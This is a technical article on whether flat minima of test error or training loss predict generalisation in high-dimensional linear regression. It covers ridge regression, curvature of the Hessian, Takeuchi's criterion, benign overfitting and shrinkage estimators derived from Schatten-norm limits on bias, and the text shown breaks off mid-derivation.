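# Flat and sharp minima of test error in high-dimensional linear regression, and whether flatness predicts better generalisation

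## Linear regression, test error and the three surfaces that can be flat

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each of several measured quantities, called features, by a weight, called a coefficient, and adding up the results. The usual way of choosing the coefficients is least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805 to fit curves to planetary data. Today a researcher might use it to predict the right drug dose from the activity of thousands of genes, with data from only a few hundred patients.

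Fitting a linear regression means choosing the coefficients that minimise an error. A minimum is flat if the error rises slowly as the coefficients move away from it, and sharp if the error rises quickly. Many machine-learning researchers expect flat minima to generalise better, meaning that models at flat minima make smaller errors on new data. This idea developed in work on neural networks, where exact calculation is rarely possible. In linear regression most of the relevant quantities have formulas, so the claim is much easier to check.

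### The model and its errors

Suppose there are N training examples, each with d features and one label, the number to predict. Put the features in a matrix X with N rows and d columns, and the labels in a vector y. The model is

y = Xβ₀ + ε,

where β₀ is the vector of true coefficients, which nobody knows, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares picks the coefficients β that minimise ‖y − Xβ‖², the sum of squared errors on the training examples. If no feature is a combination of the others, which requires d to be at most N, the answer is unique: β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

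The training loss is the average squared error on the data used for fitting. Test error is the expected squared error of the fitted model on new data, excluding the noise in the new labels, which would add the same σ² for every model. When the features of new points are independent and have equal variance, test error is proportional to ‖β̂ − β₀‖², the squared distance between the fitted and the true coefficients.

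In the literature, "generalises better" can also mean having a smaller generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. A model can have a small gap and still have a high test error. For example, a model that always predicts zero has almost no gap, because it does about equally poorly on training data and new data.

### Bias and variance, with numbers

Take two features and two training examples. The first example has features (1, 0) and the second has (0, 0.316), so each label depends on only one coefficient. Let both true coefficients equal 1 and let the noise have variance 0.25, so a typical label error is 0.5. The least-squares estimate of the first coefficient is the first label. The estimate of the second is the second label divided by 0.316, which turns a label error of 0.5 into a coefficient error of about 1.6.

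If new points have independent features of variance one, the average test error of least squares is 2.75, with 0.25 from the first coefficient and 2.5 from the second. Least squares fits both training examples perfectly, but setting both coefficients to zero would give a lower test error of 2.

To see where the 2.75 comes from, imagine redrawing the label noise many times and refitting each time. The fits have an average, which may lie away from β₀, and they scatter around that average. The distance from the average to the truth is the bias, and the scatter is the variance. Write β̂ − β₀ as the deviation of β̂ from its average plus the deviation of that average from β₀, then square and take expectations. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. So

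expected squared distance = squared bias + variance.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* that the split of error into bias and variance holds for any estimator, linear or not, whose squared length has a finite average. Least squares has no bias, so its entire error here is variance, and the covariance matrix of its coefficients is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, no other unbiased estimator that is linear in the labels has less variance, so a linear estimator with lower error must have some bias.

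Accepting some bias can greatly reduce the error. Halving both least-squares coefficients makes the estimates average 0.5 where the truth is 1, which adds 0.25 of squared bias per coefficient, or 0.5 in all. It also halves their scatter, which cuts the variance from 2.75 to a quarter of that, about 0.69. The total falls from 2.75 to 1.19.

### Ridge regression

Halving every coefficient is crude, since the first was already estimated well. Ridge regression shrinks more selectively. It minimises ‖y − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖², where α ≥ 0 is the regularisation strength and the second term penalises large coefficients. The solution is (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

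The formula is easiest to read along the eigenvectors of XᵀX, the directions that XᵀX only rescales. The eigenvalue x of a direction measures how much the training examples vary along it. In that direction, the least-squares coefficient has variance σ²/x, and ridge multiplies the coefficient by the shrinkage factor x/(x + α). The eigenvalues in the example are 1 and 0.1, so α = 0.25 gives shrinkage factors of 0.8 and 0.29 and a test error of 0.20 + 0.71 = 0.91. Ridge beats uniform halving because it shrinks strongly only in the direction where the training examples vary little.

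Weak directions become a serious problem when the number of features d approaches the number of examples N, so that the aspect ratio γ = d/N approaches 1. Suppose the entries of X are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/N. *Flat Minima in Linear Estimation and an Extended Gauss Markov Theorem* (Segert, 2023) uses this set-up. Suppose also that the features of new points have the same variance. The eigenvalues of XᵀX then average 1 for any γ, but for large matrices they spread between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². At γ = 0.2 that range is 0.31 to 2.09. At γ = 0.8 it is 0.011 to 3.59, and least squares multiplies the noise variance by about 90 in the weakest direction.

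Averaged over all directions the multiplier is 1/(1 − γ), which gives least squares a test error of σ²γ/(1 − γ). It diverges as γ approaches 1. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, set this known result beside a formula for ridge at its best regularisation strength. In the units used here that strength is α = σ²/β², where β² is the average squared true coefficient. Their formulas give these test errors when σ² = β² = 1:

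| γ = d/N | All coefficients zero | Least squares | Ridge, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 19.00 | 0.58 |

Least squares has a higher test error than even the all-zero model in this table because the noise is strong. With weaker noise it would do better at small γ, but its test error would still become very large near γ = 1.

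When d exceeds N, XᵀX has at least d − N zero eigenvalues and the least-squares solution is no longer unique. Infinitely many coefficient vectors, called interpolating solutions, fit the training data exactly, and they generally form a space of d − N dimensions. A common choice is the one with the smallest norm ‖β‖, which is also the limit of the ridge solution as α shrinks to zero. Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill on the training loss, converges to the same solution if it starts from zero coefficients and takes small enough steps.

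*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) separates two problems that arise as the penalty goes to zero. Directions that the training data miss create bias, and directions that the data barely cover make the variance very large. In the Gaussian model, the variance for γ > 1 is σ²/(γ − 1), so it falls again as features are added, while the bias grows.

### Why the error becomes a predictable number

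The figures in the table are limits as d and N grow without bound with d/N fixed. They do not depend on which training set was drawn, even though X and its effect on the fit are random.

For the estimators considered here, the test error in the Gaussian model is a bias term plus a variance term, averaged over the d eigenvalues of XᵀX. Individual eigenvalues are random, but for large matrices their histogram settles on a fixed shape, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which depends only on γ. The test error therefore hardly varies. It also doesn't depend on the direction of β₀, because the Gaussian distribution is rotationally symmetric.

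The error formulas work at ordinary problem sizes. Hastie and colleagues bound the chance deviations for ridge by a quantity that shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√N, and Segert's simulations with only 100 training examples track the predicted curves closely. The formulas also don't seem to require exactly Gaussian data. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) describe two principles that explain much of this. When dimension and sample size grow together, the covariance matrices behave like those of Gaussian data, and the random sample covariance in the error formulas can be replaced with an expression in the fixed population covariance. However, Hastie and colleagues say they do not expect the Gaussian replacement to work for every data distribution.

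### Depth, curvature and the Hessian

The simplest curve with a minimum is a parabola,

E(w) = m + ½c(w − w*)².

The error curve m + ½c(w − w*)² is a parabola with its lowest point at w*. The error there is m, and a deeper minimum has a lower m. The number c is the second derivative, or curvature. Moving a distance δ away from w* raises the error by ½cδ², so a step of 0.1 raises it by 0.04 when c = 8 and by 0.01 when c = 2. A minimum with low curvature is flat and one with high curvature is sharp. Most smooth curves look like a parabola close to their minimum, so c can describe their shape there, but it may describe them poorly further out.

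The depth of a minimum does not determine its curvature. A sharp curve with minimum value m = 1.00 and curvature c = 8 is lower at its minimum than a flat curve with m = 1.05 and c = 1. But at a distance of 0.2 from their respective minima, the sharp curve has risen to 1.16 and the flat one only to 1.07.

Curvature also has a unit, error per squared unit of w. Rewrite the same curve in a unit ten times smaller, so that every value of w becomes ten times larger, and c falls by a factor of a hundred although nothing about the problem has changed. To call a minimum flat therefore means little until one has said which surface it lies on and what scale measures the horizontal distance. (Segert reports the square root of the second derivative, κ, which shrinks by ten in the same conversion.)

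With many variables the error is a surface, and its curvature depends on the direction. The entry in row i and column j of the Hessian matrix H is the second derivative of the error with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. A step of length δ from the minimum in the direction of a unit vector v raises the error by about ½δ²vᵀHv. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. If they are 8 and 0.1, the surface is a narrow valley, and a step of length 0.1 raises the error by 0.04 across the valley but only 0.0005 along it.

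The usual single-number measures of sharpness are the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) calls them worst-case and average sharpness. The two measures can rank minima differently. A minimum with eigenvalues 8 and 0.1 is sharper than one with eigenvalues 5 and 5 by the largest eigenvalue, but flatter by the trace.

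### Three surfaces

A flat minimum in regression can be a minimum of any of three surfaces, and evidence about one surface does not necessarily apply to another.

**Test error over the weights.** This surface gives the expected error on new data for each vector of d weights (the neural-network word for coefficients). In linear regression it is a bowl with its lowest point at β₀, where the error is zero because the definition leaves out label noise. Plotting it requires knowing β₀ or having an unlimited supply of fresh data. Its flatness matters because a fitted model is almost never exactly at the bottom, and the same distance from β₀ adds less error where the bowl is shallow. The question is whether the bowl's curvature can distinguish a good fitted solution from a bad one.

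**Training loss over the weights.** This surface is also plotted over the d weights, but its height is the average error on the N training examples, so anyone with the training data can compute it. The claim that flat minima generalise better in neural networks usually concerns this surface. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes the link as widely recognised, and the usual citation for it is a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Linear regression offers a simpler version of the question. If two weight vectors fit the training data equally well, as two interpolating solutions do, does the curvature of the training loss around each one show which will predict better?

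The answer may matter beyond regression. A neural network so large that training barely changes its weights behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of random features, and Hastie and colleagues use this to connect their formulas to deep learning. They warn that the correspondence covers only this "lazy" training; ordinary networks learn their features during training.

**Test error over the regularisation strength.** Each estimator has its own curve, which gives its test error after refitting at each value of α. Changing α shifts all d weights at once. The flatness claim here is about tuning. The best α depends on σ² and β², which a practitioner does not know, so the standard substitute is cross-validation, which fits on part of the training data, scores on the rest, and keeps the α with the best score. The scores are noisy, so the chosen α usually misses the minimum.

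Segert studied this curve and found that ridge regression, which can always reach the lowest test error, may have a sharper minimum than a rival estimator. Segert compares this to neural networks, where the randomness comes from the training algorithm instead of cross-validation. The questions for the error curve are whether a flatter minimum can make up for a higher test error when the choice of α is noisy, and on what scale of α flatness should be measured.

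## Curvature over the weights: why it does not rank solutions in linear regression

In linear regression, test error plotted over the weights is a bowl with its lowest point at the true coefficients β₀. The bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so its curvature cannot be used to rank fitted solutions. The training loss also has constant curvature, so it cannot be used to rank them by flatness either.

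### The shape of the test-error bowl

Take a new data point with feature vector x. Its label is xᵀβ₀ plus noise, and the fitted model predicts xᵀβ̂. Leaving out the noise, the prediction is off by xᵀ(β̂ − β₀). Squaring this and averaging over new points gives

test error = (β̂ − β₀)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β₀), where Σ is the average of xxᵀ.

For features with mean zero, Σ is their covariance matrix. In the Gaussian model of the previous section, Σ was a multiple of the identity matrix, so test error was proportional to the squared distance from β₀. From here on, the features can have any covariance and keep their own scale, without the factor 1/N. Lu, Goodhill and Hu (2026), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*, start from the same formula and add σ² for the noise in the new label.

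Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s, a displacement of size δ from β₀ adds sδ² to the test error, so curvature weights the squared displacement. The Hessian of the test error is 2Σ, which does not depend on β̂. Its largest eigenvalue and trace are therefore the same at every solution, however far the solution is from β₀. Solutions differ in test error only because their displacements β̂ − β₀ differ.

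### How curvature cancels in least squares

Differences in curvature between data sets need not change how well least squares does on average. For example, with two features, least squares does equally well on average when Σ = diag(100, 1) and when Σ = diag(1, 1), even though the same error in the first coefficient adds a hundred times as much to the test error in the first case.

Given the training features X, the least-squares coefficients have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so their expected test error is σ² tr((XᵀX)⁻¹Σ). If the features are Gaussian, X can be written as ZΣ^½, where the entries of Z are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Then

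(XᵀX)⁻¹ = Σ^(−½)(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Σ^(−½),

and inside the trace the two outer factors cancel against Σ. What remains is σ² tr((ZᵀZ)⁻¹), which does not contain Σ. The average of (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ is the identity matrix divided by N − d − 1, as long as N is larger than d + 1. So

expected test error = σ²d/(N − d − 1).

The formula is old, and *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that, with Gaussian features, it also gives the lowest error any estimator can guarantee for every β₀.

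With Σ = diag(100, 1) and N = 103 training examples, N − d − 1 is 100, and the two directions compare as follows.

| Coefficient | Variance of its feature | Curvature of test error | Typical error in the coefficient | Contribution to test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 200 | 0.01σ | σ²/100 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0.1σ | σ²/100 |

The first direction is a hundred times sharper, but a feature that varies more also gives more information about its coefficient. The squared error in that coefficient is a hundred times smaller, so the product of sharpness and squared error is the same in both directions.

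The cancellation occurs because least squares makes the same predictions whatever units the features are in. Dividing the first feature by ten turns diag(100, 1) into diag(1, 1), but the fitted coefficient becomes ten times larger, so every prediction stays the same. The difference in curvature between the two therefore cannot affect the test error of least squares. Ridge regression lacks this property because its penalty on ‖β‖² depends on the units of the coefficients.

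The result also holds for many kinds of non-Gaussian data. Hastie and colleagues state that the least-squares limit from the previous section, σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, holds for any Σ whose eigenvalues are bounded away from zero, provided the features are linear mixtures of independent variables with finite fourth moments. For other features, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* shows that this limit is a lower bound. Their error can be higher, but a flatter Σ cannot bring it below the limit.

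The cancellation requires new data that resemble the training data. Suppose that in the example above the second feature becomes as variable in new data as the first, with variance 100. The typical error of 0.1σ in the second coefficient then contributes σ² instead of σ²/100, and the total rises from 0.02σ² to 1.01σ². Here the curvature of test error matters a great deal, because the second feature varied less in the training data and least squares therefore estimated its coefficient less accurately. *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* (Han and Xu, 2026) treats this situation, called covariate shift, as a weighted error whose weights need not match the training covariance.

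### Curvature together with gradient noise

For other models and other kinds of noise, the cancellation may be incomplete. A more general formula covers these cases, and its derivation takes four steps. Let H be the Hessian of the expected loss at its minimum θ*, and let C be the covariance of the loss gradient at θ* across training examples.

1. The average gradient over N training examples, g, is not exactly zero at θ*, because the sample is finite. Its covariance is C/N.
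2. Near θ* the training loss has roughly the Hessian H, so its minimum lies at about θ* − H⁻¹g.
3. Moving there from θ* raises the expected loss on new data by ½gᵀH⁻¹g, which averages tr(H⁻¹C)/(2N).
4. The same move lowers the training loss by about the same amount.

The generalisation gap, here with the noise in new labels included, is therefore about

tr(H⁻¹C)/N.

The correction term in Takeuchi's information criterion (1976) approximates the gap between test and training error as tr(H⁻¹C)/N, where H is the Hessian of the loss and C is the covariance of the gradient noise. If C stayed fixed, a sharper minimum would have a smaller gap, because the minimum of the training loss would land closer to θ*. But in least squares C changes with the curvature. With squared error as the loss, H is 2Σ and C is 4σ²Σ, so H⁻¹C is 2σ² times the identity and the gap is 2σ²d/N, which doesn't depend on Σ.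 In the example with 103 training examples this gives 0.0388σ², very close to the exact value of 0.0394σ². The approximation is poor when d is comparable to N. At d/N = 0.8 it gives 1.6σ², while the true gap for large N is 4.8σ². However, the exact value doesn't depend on Σ either.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, give an example in which curvature does not help predict generalisation. The model estimates the mean of some measurements by minimising the average squared distance to them, so the Hessian is 2 in every direction, whatever the measurements are. For a single quantity with variance V, the expected gap between test and training error is 2V/N, where N is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, the gap is 0.02 if the variance is 1 and 0.5 if the variance is 25, although the two minima are equally flat.

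Thomas and colleagues compared the criterion with flatness in neural networks. They trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training examples. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute H and C exactly. Across these models, tr(H⁻¹C)/N tracked the generalisation gap closely, while the trace of the Hessian alone was much more weakly related to it. In a smaller experiment on 2,000 SVHN images, they varied the width of a network and the share of random training labels, and the criterion matched the gap better than the parameter count did.

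Thomas and colleagues computed H and C on test data, so the criterion explains the gap but still requires fresh data. Inverting H is also a problem, because most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian are close to zero, which makes H⁻¹ very large. They had to discard the small eigenvalues before inverting. They also found that after early training, H and C point in nearly the same directions and differ mainly in scale, much as in least squares.

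Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 5,000 networks of 12 architectures, the largest with about 134 million parameters. They approximated the criterion because calculating it exactly would take nearly 200 terabytes of memory even for ResNet-8, a small network. Their estimates correlated well with the generalisation gap when the networks were close to the "lazy" training regime, where they behave like linear models, but the correlation disappeared away from that regime. Their theory predicts this, because the derivation above requires the fitted weights to have a Gaussian distribution around a single well-defined minimum, and a network that learns its features has no such minimum.

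*Flatness After All?* (2025), which defends a flatness measure named soft rank, also concedes that curvature does not alone determine the generalisation gap when a model is misspecified and its predicted probabilities are unreliable, as often happens in practice with limited data. The evidence from networks therefore agrees with the linear calculation at least in that predicting the gap requires the gradient noise as well as the Hessian.

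### Training loss around interpolating solutions

The training loss is (1/N)‖y − Xβ‖². It is quadratic in β, and its Hessian is 2XᵀX/N at every β. Only the features enter. (Authors who halve the squared error get XᵀX/N.)

The training-loss surface can be a poor estimate of the test-error bowl because it has XᵀX/N in place of Σ. If Σ is the identity and d/N = 0.8, the test-error bowl is round, but the eigenvalues of XᵀX/N run from 0.011 to 3.59. The least-squares coefficients are most uncertain in the directions where the training loss is flattest. Since the test-error bowl is round, these flattest directions contribute most to the test error.

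Partial least squares shows how relying on the estimate can increase test error. This method minimises the training loss over a small space of coefficient vectors that grows one dimension at a time. As the space grows, the test error first falls and then climbs towards that of ordinary least squares. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between XᵀX/N and Σ when d and N are comparable. Their method searches the same space but scores each candidate on training examples that were not used to fit it. In their simulations, it beat partial least squares in every setting, by up to 63%.

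Interpolating solutions all have zero training loss. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) explains that flatness can't separate the good ones from the bad ones, because the Hessian is the same at all of them. The Hessian has zero eigenvalues because moving from one interpolating solution to another doesn't change the loss. The argument also covers loss functions other than squared error, for which the Hessian is XᵀDX/N, where D is a diagonal matrix that depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. All interpolating solutions make the same predictions on the training data, so D is the same for each.

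The smallest example has one training point, x = (1, 2), with label y = 5. The weights (1, 2) fit it, since 1 + 4 = 5, and so do the weights (5, 0). The Hessian at both is

2xxᵀ = [[2, 4], [4, 8]],

with eigenvalues 10 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction (2, −1), and the two solutions lie on a line in exactly that direction.

If new points have independent features with variance 1 and the true weights are (1, 2), the first solution has a test error of 0 and the second has 4² + 2² = 20. If the true weights are (5, 0), these errors swap, and if they are (3, 1), both solutions have a test error of 5. All of these true weights fit the training point equally well, so nothing computed from the training loss could show which is correct. The line of solutions is also infinite. For example, the weights (101, −48) fit the training point perfectly with the same curvature, but their test error is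 12,500 if the true weights are (1, 2).

In models with more than one layer, the curvature varies between interpolating solutions, so it could be used to rank them.

The two solutions in the example differ in norm. Gradient descent from zero finds (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm, so one could rank solutions by norm instead of curvature. This sometimes works, but it amounts to a guess that the true coefficients are small. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports a case where ranking by norm fails. The minimum-norm solution on the MNIST images of handwritten digits had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a preprocessing step that picks out edges, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proves the stronger result that linear models with enough parameters can bring both training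 and test error close to zero while their weights are arbitrarily large and arbitrarily far from the truth. This is possible because, for a finite set of examples, the weights of such a model can move in some directions without changing the error on those examples. The same paper argues that a flat minimum may be sufficient for good generalisation on a given problem but is never necessary.

Definitions of sharpness that include the norm of the weights can rank interpolating solutions. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, multiply the squared norm of the weights by the trace of the Hessian. In the example with one training point, this gives 5 × 10 = 50 for (1, 2) and 25 × 10 = 250 for (5, 0). The difference comes entirely from the norm, and the ranking is wrong whenever the true weights are near (5, 0).

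Zou and colleagues apply their measure to ridge regression and conclude that a larger penalty leads to a flatter minimum, and so to less error when the data change. But the trace of their Hessian, which includes the penalty term, increases with the penalty. The measure falls only because the weights shrink faster than the trace grows. In their simulation, they trained on 50 points and then rotated the true coefficients away from their original direction, and more heavily penalised models lost less accuracy. Shrinkage would help in that test with or without any link to flatness, since once the true coefficients have rotated by more than 90 degrees, predicting zero gives less error than using any positive multiple of the original ones.

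### Benign overfitting

Flatness still helps explain when an interpolating solution can predict well even though it fits the noise in the training labels. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) study the minimum-norm interpolating solution. They find that the fitted noise does little harm if it spreads over many directions in which the features vary little, which are the directions in which the quadratic test error is flat.

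Suppose, for example, that there are N = 100 training examples, one strong feature with variance 1 and true coefficient 1, and 10,000 weak features, each with variance 0.001 and true coefficient 0. Let σ² = 1. There are so many weak features that each training example has a nearly unique pattern of them. The minimum-norm solution can use these patterns to fit whatever part of each label the strong feature doesn't explain.

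To fit noise of variance 1 exactly, the model needs a weight of only about 0.03 on each weak feature. Each such weight adds 0.03² × 0.001, or roughly one millionth, to the test error. Over 10,000 features that comes to about 0.01, a hundredth of the noise variance.

The weak features also shrink the strong feature's coefficient. Fitting with them present is almost the same as running ridge regression on the strong feature alone, with a penalty equal to the total variance of the weak features, here 10. This multiplies the strong coefficient by 100/(100 + 10) = 0.91. Han and Xu derive this hidden penalty exactly, as the number τ for which the sum of s/(s + τ) over all eigenvalues s of Σ equals N. Here τ is about 0.1, and the shrinkage factor 1/(1 + τ) is again 0.91.

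The table varies the weak features and uses the formulas that Hastie and colleagues give for features of unequal variance.

| Weak features | Variance of each | Trace of Σ | Error from lost signal | Error from fitted noise | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 11 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
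| 200 | 0.05 | 11 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

Always predicting zero has a test error of 1, so the models in the last two rows are useless. The first two models are good, though worse than least squares on the strong feature alone, which would have a test error of about 0.01.

The weak directions are ten times flatter in the second row than in the first, but the error from fitted noise barely changes. A feature with a tenth of the variance needs weights about three times larger to absorb the same noise, and squaring those weights cancels the effect of the lower curvature. The same cancellation occurs in least squares. How much the noise is diluted depends on the number of weak directions relative to N, which is why 200 of them are too few in the last row. Their flatness does matter for the signal. In the third row, the weak features vary as much as the strong one, so the hidden penalty is huge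 and almost all of the signal disappears.

Bartlett and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Order the eigenvalues of Σ from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and for each k define two "effective ranks" of the eigenvalues after the k-th:

r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)/λ_{k+1}, R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)²/(sum of λᵢ² for i > k).

If m eigenvalues remain and all are equal, both ranks are m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of N. Then the error from fitted noise is, up to constant factors,

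σ²(k*/N + N/R_{k*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* strong coefficients, and the second is the error from fitting the noise with the remaining coefficients. In the first row of the table, k* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, which gives 0.01 + 0.01. For the fit to preserve the signal, the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the largest must also be small compared with N.

To meet these requirements, the eigenvalues must fall slowly enough to leave many similar weak directions, but fast enough that their total stays small. With infinitely many features and a fixed Σ, only a narrow range of spectra qualifies. Eigenvalues that fall like 1/(k (ln k)^b) qualify if b is larger than 1, but those that fall like any other power of k do not. The requirements are much easier to meet when the number of features is finite and grows faster than N. A small amount of independent noise of equal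 variance in every feature is then enough, if its total variance is small compared with N but not exponentially small.

In some problems the hidden penalty is enough. Hastie and colleagues describe a model in which many noisy features reflect a few underlying variables, on which the labels also depend. With enough features, the best explicit ridge penalty in this model goes to zero. That result depends on the true coefficients β₀ lining up with the high-variance directions of the features. When β₀ has no preferred direction relative to Σ, they find that a well-tuned ridge penalty always beats interpolation.

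It is less clear how far this carries over to neural networks. Even for very wide networks in lazy training, the features violate the theorem's independence assumption, and Bartlett and colleagues describe the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

Benign overfitting supports part of the flatness idea. Moving the weights along flat directions of test error raises that error only slightly, so a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well when there are many such directions. But this flatness is a property of Σ, so every solution to the same problem shares it. In the first problem in the table, one can add any vector orthogonal to the training examples to the minimum-norm solution and still fit the training data perfectly. The curvature of the training loss and test error stays the same, but the test error can be as large as one likes.

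Even between problems, the usual measures of sharpness predict test error poorly. The largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1 in every row of the table. The trace differs between the first and third rows, but it is 11 in both the first and last rows, where the test errors are 0.027 and 1.00. The number of flat directions of the training loss is no better a predictor, since it is 9,901 in both the first and third rows.

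## Three ways to shrink, derived from a limit on bias

Curvature over the weights cannot rank fitted solutions, so we turn to the curve of test error against the regularisation strength α. Segert compares this curve for ridge, nuclear and spectral regression. All three estimators minimise variance under a limit on bias, and they differ only in the measure of bias used.

### Limiting the bias matrix

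A linear estimator multiplies the labels by a matrix, β̂ = Ly. The d × N matrix L may depend on the features X in any way, but not on the labels. Least squares and ridge both have this form.

Substituting y = Xβ₀ + ε and averaging over the noise gives an average estimate of LXβ₀. The bias is therefore

LXβ₀ − β₀ = Bβ₀, where B = LX − I.

Segert calls the d × d matrix B the bias operator. The covariance of the estimate is σ²LLᵀ, so the total variance is σ² tr(LLᵀ), which does not depend on β₀. An estimator is unbiased for every β₀ only if B = 0, and by the Gauss–Markov theorem, least squares has the lowest variance among these estimators.

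Limiting the length of Bβ₀ does not usefully control the bias, because β₀ is unknown and a limit on the bias at one particular β₀ achieves nothing. Fessler and Hero (1993), in *Cramér-Rao Lower Bounds for Biased Image Reconstruction*, give a simple example. A single measurement Y has unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the estimate pT + (1 − p)Y pulls it towards a guess T. This estimate has variance (1 − p)² and bias p(T − θ). If θ equals T, the bias is zero for every p, even at p = 1, where the estimate does not depend on the data and has no variance.

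The rate at which the bias changes with θ is more informative. Its size is p whatever θ is. Fessler and Hero show that if this rate is at most δ, the variance is at least (1 − δ)², and the estimator with p = δ reaches that minimum. For a linear estimator with many coefficients, the corresponding rate of change is the matrix B. So Segert limits the size of B and solves

minimise ½ tr(LLᵀ) subject to ‖LX − I‖ₚ ≤ C,

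where C ≥ 0 sets how much bias to allow and ‖·‖ₚ is a Schatten norm.

### Schatten norms

A matrix turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. For a symmetric matrix they are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. The Schatten norm with parameter p ≥ 1 combines the singular values σᵢ(M) of a matrix M into one number:

‖M‖ₚ = (Σ σᵢ(M)ᵖ)^(1/p).

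Here σᵢ(M) is unrelated to the noise variance σ². At p = 1 the formula gives the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. At p = 2 it gives the Frobenius norm, which is also the square root of the sum of squared entries. As p goes to infinity it approaches the spectral norm, the largest singular value.

If an estimator multiplies the least-squares coefficient along each eigenvector of XᵀX by a shrinkage factor s, the singular values of B are the numbers q = 1 − s. Each q is the fraction of the true coefficient in that direction that the estimator removes on average. The nuclear norm of B is the sum of these fractions, and the spectral norm is the largest.

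The spectral norm of B is also the largest possible bias when β₀ has length 1. If the entries of β₀ are instead independent draws with mean zero and variance β², the expected squared bias is β²‖B‖₂², where ‖B‖₂ is the Frobenius norm. Minimising σ² tr(LLᵀ) + β²‖B‖₂² then minimises the expected squared distance between β̂ and β₀. The solution is ridge with α = σ²/β², the best regularisation strength from the formulas of Hastie and colleagues. The nuclear norm has no similar interpretation as a worst-case or average bias. Researchers often use it as a convex substitute for the rank of a matrix, and the rank of B is the number of independent directions with any bias.

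### The proof

Segert first notes that the problem has exactly one solution, because the matrices L that satisfy the limit form a closed convex set and tr(LLᵀ) is strictly convex. The proof then narrows the form of that solution until only one number per direction is left to choose.

Each row of L is a combination of the columns of X plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder does not change LX, so it does not affect the bias, but it adds to tr(LLᵀ). The best L therefore has no remainder and equals QXᵀ for some d × d matrix Q. Since LX = I + B, we get Q = (I + B)(XᵀX)⁻¹, so β̂ is I + B times the least-squares solution. The total variance, in units of σ², is tr((I + B)(XᵀX)⁻¹(I + B)ᵀ).

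**Q shares its eigenvectors with XᵀX.** With the eigenvectors of XᵀX as axes, XᵀX is diagonal with entries x₁, …, x_d. An off-diagonal entry bᵢⱼ of B adds bᵢⱼ²/xⱼ to the variance. Deleting the off-diagonal entries therefore lowers the variance, and by an inequality that Ky Fan published in 1951, it never raises a Schatten norm. For example, the matrix with rows (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.5) has singular values 0.8 and 0.2. Deleting its off-diagonal entries makes both 0.5, which leaves the nuclear norm at 1 but lowers the Frobenius norm from 0.82 to 0.71 and the spectral norm from 0.8 to 0.5. So the best B is diagonal in these axes, and so is Q.

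**One number per direction.** Call the diagonal entries of B −q₁, …, −q_d. The problem is now to minimise

½ Σ (1 − qᵢ)²/xᵢ

under a limit on the size of the vector of q's. No q can be negative, since flipping its sign would lower the variance and leave the norm unchanged. None can exceed 1 either, because 2 − q would give the same variance with no larger norm, and the problem has only one solution. Every shrinkage factor 1 − q therefore lies between 0 and 1.

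Raising q slightly in a direction with eigenvalue x lowers the objective at the rate (1 − q)/x. For a given q, this rate is largest in the weak directions, where x is small. The best q in each direction depends on how this rate compares with the rate at which raising q uses up the limit on bias. That second rate depends on the norm used to measure the bias.

Under the nuclear norm, a given increase in q uses up the same amount of the bias limit in every direction. At the optimum, all directions with some bias must therefore have the same rate of saving, which we can call 1/α. Setting (1 − q)/x = 1/α gives a shrinkage factor of 1 − q = x/α. In a direction with x > α, even the first bit of bias saves at a rate of only 1/x, which is less than 1/α, so the least-squares coefficient stays as it is. The shrinkage factor is therefore min(1, x/α).

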